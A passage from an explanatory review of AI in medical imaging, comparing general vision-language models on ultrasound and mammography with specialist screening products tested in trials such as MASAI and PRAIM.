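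In *EchoVLM*, She, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 208,941 cases with 1.47 million images from 15 hospitals to build a general ultrasound model. Gynaecology makes up 35% of the cases, the heart 25% and the breast 7%. The 14,562 breast cases include 849 cancers and only 15 normal breasts, so a model trained on this collection would get many examples of breast lumps but almost none of an ordinary screening exam.

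The researchers turned the hospital reports into 1.8 million training questions and answers. Medical experts wrote 21 templates, which general AI models used to generate question-and-answer pairs. Some answers came directly from the reports. A group of AI models checked the open-ended pairs, and experts reviewed a random sample.

A preliminary test used the same two general models before and after fine-tuning on ultrasound. The table shows how closely their reports matched the doctors' reports, on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU-1 is the version of BLEU that counts single words.

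| Model | BLEU-1 before | BLEU-1 after | BERTScore before | BERTScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 7.1 | 51.8 | 14.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.4 | 46.3 | 15.4 | 70.2 |

The architecture and starting weights were the same before and after, so the new data caused the improvement. It isn't clear what the models learned from it. BLEU rewards familiar phrasing, so some of the 40 points probably come from style rather than better reading of the images.

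EchoVLM adds new layers to Qwen2-VL. Each block keeps a frozen copy of the original layer, to preserve the model's general knowledge, and adds several trainable "experts" beside it. One expert processes every token (a small piece of text or image), and a router sends each token to two of the others. Training first updated only the new parts, then made small adjustments to the rest.

EchoVLM's reports scored 7.58 points higher than Qwen2-VL's on BLEU-1 and 3.45 points higher on ROUGE-1, a similar measure. The comparison is probably with the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, since fine-tuning alone added about 40 points. If so, the data raised scores about five times as much as the new architecture did. If the preliminary scores carry over, EchoVLM would lead the fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, which has none of the new layers, by only about two points.

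### Generated questions and answers

Developers without access to hospital archives can generate training data with another AI model. In *MedGR²*, Zhi, Guo and Li (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write roughly 150,000 pairs of questions and answers about medical images over three rounds. A smaller model scored each pair for accuracy, sound reasoning and relevance, and the researchers kept the pairs with high scores. They used these to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, then trained it further with GRPO.

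The table gives accuracy in percent on OmniMedVQA, a benchmark that covers eight modalities but has no separate category for mammography.

| Modality | Original model | Fine-tuned on generated data | With GRPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 60.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| OCT (cross-sections of the retina) | 67.4 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| Fundus | 67.7 | 73.1 | 95.6 |
| X-ray | 74.0 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| Dermoscopy | 62.5 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
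| Microscopy | 61.9 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| MRI | 58.4 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| Ultrasound | 50.5 | 47.1 | 46.5 |

Every modality improved except ultrasound, which started out weakest and got worse at both stages. The ultrasound questions weren't impossible, since in the same comparison HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 81.7% on them and a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 69.9% without fine-tuning.

The method generates new text but no new images, so a thousand new questions about the same ultrasound frame don't add another patient to the training data. The quality of the questions also depends on how accurately Gemini reads the image, and Gemini models do poorly on ultrasound. If Gemini misreads a frame and the scoring model doesn't filter out the mistake, the mistake ends up in the training data.

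Selecting good pairs helped overall. Fine-tuning on the 2,000 highest-scoring pairs gave 84.6%, better than fine-tuning on 11,000 unselected ones. GRPO helped most with only 1,000 to 4,000 selected pairs, and with 8,000 the model did slightly better without it.

The overall scores call for some caution, because the paper gives the original model 60.3% in one comparison and 73.6% in another. The final 87.5% is also hard to reconcile with the scores by modality. MRI makes up 42.8% of the training data and CT 20.6%. If the test had the same mix, the reported MRI and CT scores would limit the total to about 85%, even with perfect scores on everything else.

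### Shrunken images and missing frames

Extra data can't help a model find something that its input doesn't show. In training QoQ-Med, Dai and colleagues shrank images to at most 524,288 pixels and reduced every video or 3D scan to four evenly spaced frames. They applied both limits under every training method, so their experiments can't measure the effect of either.

A mammogram of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels has 12 million pixels, 23 times the limit, so each side must shrink by a factor of about 4.8. On many digital detectors, one pixel covers about 0.07 mm of the breast, so a round calcification 0.3 mm across is about four pixels wide and covers about 14 pixels of the original image. The table shows what remains of the calcification at three input sizes.

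| Input size | Area that one pixel covers | Share of one pixel that the calcification fills |
|---|---|---|
| 627 by 836 (QoQ-Med's limit) | 0.33 by 0.33 mm | 63% |
| 518 by 518 | 0.41 by 0.54 mm | 32% |
| 448 by 448 (Google's MedSigLIP encoder) | 0.47 by 0.63 mm | 24% |

At QoQ-Med's limit, a calcification that falls inside one pixel keeps at most 63% of its contrast. If it falls on the corner where four pixels meet, each pixel shows about 16% of the contrast, which may be impossible to tell from noise. Some resizing software also skips pixels instead of averaging them, and could miss the calcification.

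Lumps should remain much easier to see, because a mass 10 mm across would still be about 30 pixels wide at QoQ-Med's limit. A cluster of calcifications may also remain visible as a faint bright patch, but the shape of each speck, which helps radiologists judge whether the cluster is dangerous, would be lost.

QoQ-Med's base model turns each square of 28 by 28 pixels into one token, so a full-size mammogram would need about 15,000 tokens and a four-view exam about 61,000. The maximum in training was 8,192 tokens, including the question and the answer. At the reduced size, a mammogram takes about 670. A model could instead read the mammogram as 23 full-resolution pieces, one at a time, but it would then have to combine the results and compare distant parts of the breast.

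A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect of shrinking mammograms. Developers would train the same model on the same mammograms at two or three input sizes, then measure its performance on masses and calcifications separately. If coarse input is a major cause of poor performance, the larger sizes should improve results much more for calcifications than for masses.

The pixel limit can't explain the poor results on breast ultrasound, because the images in BUSI are about 500 by 500 pixels, well below the limit. They are also stills, so the frame limit doesn't affect them.

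The number of frames matters more for videos and volumes. A six-second heart ultrasound at 30 frames per second has 180 frames. Four evenly spaced frames from it are more than a second apart, longer than a typical heartbeat, so no model could reliably use them to measure how much the heart contracts. A 10 mm clot in a 300 mm chest scan would appear in one of four evenly spaced slices only about 13% of the time. However, most of the CT training data in QoQ-Med consisted of single slices, so this problem affects only some of the CT datasets.

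Kumar and Blaivas describe EchoNet-Dynamic, a specialist model trained on full heart videos that shares its name with the Stanford video collection. It traces the heart's main chamber through each beat and estimates the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the chamber pumps out. Its average error was 4.1 percentage points, and its AUC for detecting heart failure was 0.97. On outside data, the error rose to 6.0 points, but the AUC was still 0.96. About 10,000 videos were enough for this narrow task, but there is no matching model trained on single frames to show how much of the accuracy comes from video.

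### Encoders that have already seen mammograms

Developers can start from an encoder already trained on many mammograms instead of collecting more for each new task. One example is Mammo-CLIP, the model in the MammoSeek tests, not Chen and colleagues' model of the same name. Its developers trained an image encoder of about 30 million parameters on mammograms and the text of their reports. For each batch of images and reports, the model learns to give matching pairs a high similarity score and all other pairs a low one, so the reports replace hand-made labels. Mammo-FM uses the same type of image encoder, trained on 821,326 mammograms from about 141,000 patients at four American institutions.

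*Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun, 2026) is a controlled test of both. The researchers compared how well five encoders told cancers from benign or normal images. They trained all five on CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned American film mammograms, with the same split by patient and the same input size of 518 by 518 pixels. They trained each encoder three times from different random starting points, for ten passes through the data. They then tested the trained models on collections from China, India and the UK without further training.

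The table gives the average AUC.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | CBIS-DDSM (US) | CMMD (China) | DMID (India) | MIAS (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Everyday photographs | 0.867 | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.630 |
| Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms with reports | 0.847 | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.669 |
| Mammo-FM | 821,326 mammograms | 0.846 | 0.561 | 0.612 | 0.681 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million photographs | 0.813 | 0.504 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
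| Rad-DINO | 5 million chest X-rays | 0.703 | – | – | – |

On the familiar collection, the two mammography encoders did slightly worse than ResNet-50, a much older design pretrained without medical images. The gap of 0.02 is small, and the margins of error overlap. It is still surprising because the developers of both encoders had reported leads of 2 to 5 points over ResNet models. Gabbualoy and colleagues suggest that those leads partly reflect differences in data splits and training recipes.

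Their recipe may also have favoured ResNet-50. DINOv2 scored only about 0.6 until they lowered its learning rate, so Rad-DINO, which has a similar design, might have done better with different settings. The small input size could also have hurt the mammography encoders if they were pretrained on larger images.

The mammography encoders did better on unfamiliar collections. Mammo-CLIP beat ResNet-50 by about 0.05 on the Chinese images and 0.10 on the Indian ones, and Mammo-FM beat it by about 0.07 on the Indian ones. Both were also ahead on the British images, but there were only 322 of these, so the difference could be due to chance. Pretraining on mammograms seems to make a model somewhat more robust, but the amount of data isn't the only factor, because Mammo-FM was pretrained on hundreds of thousands of American mammograms and had no advantage on the Chinese collection.

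Mammo-FM may also have an advantage in extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hardest to see. Its AUC there was 0.870, compared with 0.842 for ResNet-50. That subgroup has only 140 images, and Gabbualoy and colleagues treat the difference as something to investigate further.

### A new loss compared with a new hospital

The same study also tested reweighting, so its effect can be compared with that of changing patients and scanners. Gabbualoy and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a version of focal loss that depends on breast density. The weight rose from 0.25 for images of the fattiest breasts to 0.55 for the densest, and the focus on hard examples also increased with density. They also trained the network to predict the density grade, and kept everything else the same.

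| Training of ResNet-50 | AUC on CBIS-DDSM | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.867 | 0.055 |
| Density-aware loss, second task weighted 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.114 |
| Density-aware loss, second task weighted 0.3 | 0.819 | 0.116 |
| Density-aware loss, second task weighted 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.104 |

The new loss made the model worse at every setting. Calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of cancer and the actual cancer rate, roughly doubled.

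Gabbualoy and colleagues take this as evidence against weighting the loss by subgroup, but the experiment changed two things at once. The density weights were the same in all three runs, and only the weight of the second task varied, so the decline in AUC from 0.836 to 0.806 must come from the second task. Extending that trend to a second-task weight of zero gives an AUC of roughly 0.845, so the density weights alone may have lowered the AUC by about 0.02. A run with the density weights and no second task would test this. The density labels are another possible cause, since they come from the old DDSM records and may contain errors.

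Reweighting by density changes the relative weight of different kinds of mammogram, so it also provides little evidence about what would happen if a general model gave more weight to mammograms as a whole.

Moving to collections from another country lowered ResNet-50's AUC by 0.24 to 0.32, far more than the 0.03 to 0.06 it lost with the density-aware loss. At a threshold that clears 95% of cancer-free images, it detected 47% of cancers in the home collection but only 11% to 14% in the foreign ones. Gabbualoy and colleagues tested only the ordinary loss on the foreign collections, so the density-aware version might have lost more or less.

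It isn't clear which difference between the collections caused the loss. The Chinese images come from digital detectors, the Indian ones from a mix of equipment, and the British ones from scanned film, like the training set. The share of cancers ranges from 16% in the British collection to 70% in the Chinese one. That doesn't change the AUC by itself, but the type of cancer-free image does. The labels in CMMD, the Chinese collection, are based on biopsies, so its benign cases probably looked suspicious to a doctor and are harder to tell from cancer than a normal breast is.

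Equipment may partly explain these losses. All four models in the transfer test lost the least performance on the British images, the only other collection on film. This fits a scanner effect, but the British patients may also resemble the American ones more closely. To separate these explanations, researchers would need collections that differ in only one respect, such as images of the same women from two machines.

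The models' probabilities also became unreliable. Mammo-CLIP's calibration error on the Chinese collection was 0.40, so its predicted risk was off by 40 percentage points on average. Gabbualoy and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by one fixed factor, and set the factor using the American data. This reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.05.

Training on local images can do much more. Gabbualoy and colleagues cite an Australian replication of a screening model from New York University. The model's AUC fell from 0.83 on the original data to 0.76 on Australian exams, then rose to 0.84 after fine-tuning on local exams. Such fine-tuning needs labelled images from the place where the model will be used, and they are often hardest to get there.

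## Clinical trials and approved products in mammography and ultrasound

Companies that sell mammography software can train it on private hospital archives, and several have tested their products on women attending routine screening. The strongest evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

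### The MASAI trial

Two radiologists normally read each Swedish screening exam. For half of the women in the MASAI trial, the commercial program Transpara first gave the exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on exams scored 8 to 10, but the radiologists were instructed to look at the marks only after reading the images themselves.

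Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted the cancers found and the readings needed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed the same women for two years to count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a negative exam.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
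|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. The AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, with 31 cases compared with 40 in the other group, though a difference that small could be chance.

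Nearly half of the extra cancers detected came from about the last quarter of the women. Among the first 80,033, the detection rates were 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and trusted it more. Chance could also explain some of the late rise.

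The main purpose of the MASAI trial was to check that interval cancers would not increase by more than 20% when fewer radiologists read the exams. They fell by 12%, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its main goal but did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% as an effect of the AI, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, calls the decreases significant. However, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". At these interval cancer rates, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group for a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

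The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because most of it would have appeared even if no woman had avoided an interval cancer. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

Counting both kinds, the AI group had 65 more cancers than the other group, although random assignment should have given the groups about the same number. Some would probably have caused symptoms after the two years, so finding them early was useful. Others might never have harmed the woman. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. It is fairly reassuring that none of the extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts were low-grade. Results from the next screening round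 would be better evidence, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the software mainly finds them earlier.

### PRAIM and the British studies

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, with 463,094 women, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to read each exam in viewing software with AI built in, as described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The product, Vara, tagged about 60% of exams as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% of exams to be clear, a safety net warned them and showed where to look.

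Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate did not rise. However, some radiologists used the AI software to read exams it had tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which left the group without AI with a higher share of cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They used overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to exams that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI. The raw comparison would have made the AI look worse than it was, so the size of the reported gain depends on the correction. Some of the researchers worked for the company that sells the product.

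In situ cancers in the milk ducts made up a larger part of the increase in cancer detection in PRAIM than in MASAI. Their detection rate in PRAIM rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM, and the study's minimum follow-up of 200 days is too short to count interval cancers.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 26 studies published up to the end of 2025. The average gain in detection was 22% in five non-randomised studies of AI in use, including PRAIM, and 13% in three randomised or paired trials, with a margin of error that includes no gain. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that confounding would produce this pattern. Their warning is fair, but MASAI, the largest trial, doesn't fit the pattern well because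 its 29% gain is above the non-randomised average.

The paired trials may have found smaller gains in detection than MASAI because they used the AI differently. Hernström and colleagues cite two, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score as they read, which was meant to make them more alert to high-risk exams and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones.

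British studies show that some of the software's accuracy can be lost between its answer and the final decision. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes two studies of Google's system on National Health Service (NHS) exams. In the first, the software read old exams from 115,973 women at five screening services. On its own it detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers that two human readers had missed.

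In the second study, the software replaced the second reader for 45,602 women, and pairs of human readers settled the disputed cases. This process performed about as well as the ordinary one and would need 46% fewer readings. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 exams where it had correctly flagged cancer, most of them hard-to-see cancers that doctors had diagnosed later. A separate British evaluation found 10.4% more cancers with AI, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026).

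Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The cardiologist Eric Topol argues in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.* that the evidence already justifies using AI on every mammogram. Ciurescu and colleagues support AI as a second reader and for sorting exams, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The MASAI trial doesn't show whether AI could read exams alone, because at least one radiologist read every exam.

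### Heart and breast ultrasound

The best-known randomised trial of ultrasound AI is *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), which used 3,495 heart exams from one medical centre in Los Angeles. For each exam, either an AI system or a sonographer (the specialist who operates the scanner) made the first estimate of the ejection fraction. A cardiologist then reviewed the estimate without knowing where it came from.

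The cardiologists changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates by more than five percentage points, compared with 27.2% of the sonographers' estimates. When they started from the AI's estimate, their final figures were slightly closer to an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same exam (6.3 points away on average, against 7.2). This closer agreement makes it less likely that they accepted whatever number they saw.

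The trial is good evidence that AI can do this one measurement at least as well as trained staff under the conditions tested. He and colleagues excluded 274 exams with poor-quality images, which are common in ultrasound. They measured agreement between readers, not whether patients did better.

Later ultrasound studies have tested AI for taking measurements and guiding scans. In the Japanese AI-Echo trial, sonographers completed about 17 heart exams a day when software took the measurements, and about 14 on days without it. In *Artificial Intelligence–Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu et al., 2025), trained health workers without ultrasound expertise scanned 176 patients while software guided their probe movements. About 98% of their exams were good enough for diagnosis, a rate similar to that of experts. This kind of guidance helps users capture the right image, which a model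 given one saved frame can't do.

Breast ultrasound products have a weaker kind of evidence. In July 2026, DeepHealth announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its breast ultrasound software, which finds and describes lumps and drafts the report. Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026) carries the company's statement, which cites a study with 16 radiologists. In such a study, radiologists read a fixed set of exams, usually with and without the software. This can show whether the software helps them judge lumps better, but not whether a clinic using it finds more cancers or does fewer needless biopsies.

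The company's parent, RadNet, also tested the software in its own clinics and plans to use it throughout its network, which does more than 700,000 breast ultrasound exams a year. Results from those clinics could provide much better evidence if RadNet publishes them with a comparison group.

The FDA cleared the software through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This seldom requires a randomised trial. The FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't give counts by modality, because it sorts devices by the specialty panel that led the review. Mammography and breast ultrasound software both come under radiology, which made up about three quarters of the list in 2025. Heart ultrasound software can come under radiology or cardiology.

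### Why products do better than general models

The most obvious advantage these products' developers have is access to private images. ecancer reports that Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 exams from over ten countries. That is probably around 800,000 images, compared with about 42,700 in the unrestricted public collections. Vara's developers used more than two million images, and radiologists outlined findings on over 200,000 of them. The developers confirmed many of the normal labels with later screening exams, which a collection of journal figures can't provide.

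The task is also much narrower. Transpara gives a risk score and marks the image, but it doesn't write a diagnosis or answer questions, and a radiologist makes the decision. Companies often divide even mammography into several products. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* lists tools for density separately from tools for finding cancer. This specialisation matters because *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) found that software built to detect cancer did better on cancers found at screening, while software built to predict a woman's risk over the next few years did better on interval cancers.

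Products also receive the complete exam. In MASAI, the software took both views of each breast directly from the hospital's image archive. Hernström and colleagues show an exam in which the software marked a cancer 5 mm across. In a mammogram shrunk to 448 pixels a side, that cancer would be about ten pixels wide. Input size is therefore probably part of the explanation, but none of these trials compared different input sizes.

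Earlier exams may matter less for AI than radiologists' use of them suggests. Vara uses them when they are available. But *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 exams using breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles. Adding earlier exams did not significantly change the AUC of 0.93.

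The last advantage is a suitable threshold. Eisemann and colleagues set Vara's thresholds on earlier German screening exams, and Google's researchers set a separate threshold for each NHS service. Google's researchers then ran the system on new exams at 12 London sites, found that these differed from the historical ones, and adjusted the thresholds during the study. MASAI had a milder version of this problem. The manufacturer had set Transpara to place about a tenth of exams in the top risk group, but only 7.2% of the Swedish exams fell there. The specialist models in the MammoSeek tests did poorly because their thresholds had been set elsewhere.

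Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages contributes to a product's performance. A company with a large archive usually has the other advantages too, so the trials can't show that data alone explains the results.

### Other scanners, other populations and new versions

MASAI used one AI product on one manufacturer's mammography machines in one region of Sweden. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience reading screening exams. Swedish programmes also recall few women by international standards. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists most of these limits and adds that the trial has no data on ethnicity, long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

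These limits matter because results vary widely between places. Ciurescu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.890 for AI reading mammograms alone, but estimate that a new study could find an AUC anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960. The lower end would be worse than the NYU classifier's 0.80 in the MammoSeek tests. Ciurescu and colleagues recommend that each screening programme test a product on its own exams before using it.

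Software also changes faster than trials can evaluate it. Vara had ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed its AI models. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, which is no longer the latest version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian exams. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

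According to *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* in ESMO Daily Reporter, a planned British trial will test several AI products on machines from different manufacturers. This would show how AI performance varies between scanners much better than another trial of one product would.

### The risk of misplaced trust

AI improved breast screening in a trial of 100,000 women, but the trial tested a specialist product used with a radiologist. The result is no evidence that a chatbot can read mammograms, and GPT-5 did no better than chance at recognising malignant findings in one collection of them. A patient who reads about the trial could reasonably conclude that a chatbot can read her mammogram, and her doctor could make the same mistake with a general model that has done well on chest X-rays.

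An average score can hide poor performance on ultrasound. Suppose a model answers 90% of X-ray and CT questions correctly and 50% of ultrasound questions. If ultrasound makes up 5% of the test, the overall score is still 88%. The model's answers may not reveal the problem either, since some general models assign a BI-RADS category with high confidence even to a blank image.

People submit medical images to general-purpose AI models, and are sometimes encouraged to. In October 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, invited users of X to submit X-ray, PET, MRI and other medical images to it. He didn't mention that Grok's performance might differ between image types. In the 2025 DrVD-Bench tests, Grok-3 was unreliable on CT, X-ray, MRI and ultrasound images.

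Radiologists' training only partly protects them against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. The suggestions were only categories, without the fluent written reasoning that a general model would add.

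Too little trust in the software also does harm, as the 93 cancers in Google's second study show. Refusing every suggestion would be little better than accepting every one. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whom the software placed in the top 1% of risk, which helped keep false alarms down. To make such judgments well, radiologists need to know how often the software is right on the kind of image they are reading.

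U.S. regulation partly ensures that cleared products have evidence for each modality they are sold for. The FDA clears a device for a stated use, so a company can't rely on its mammography results to sell software for breast ultrasound. A developer can stay outside this process by offering a general model without claiming that it diagnoses disease. The process then doesn't require the developer to publish separate results for each modality, even though users may upload ultrasound images to the model.
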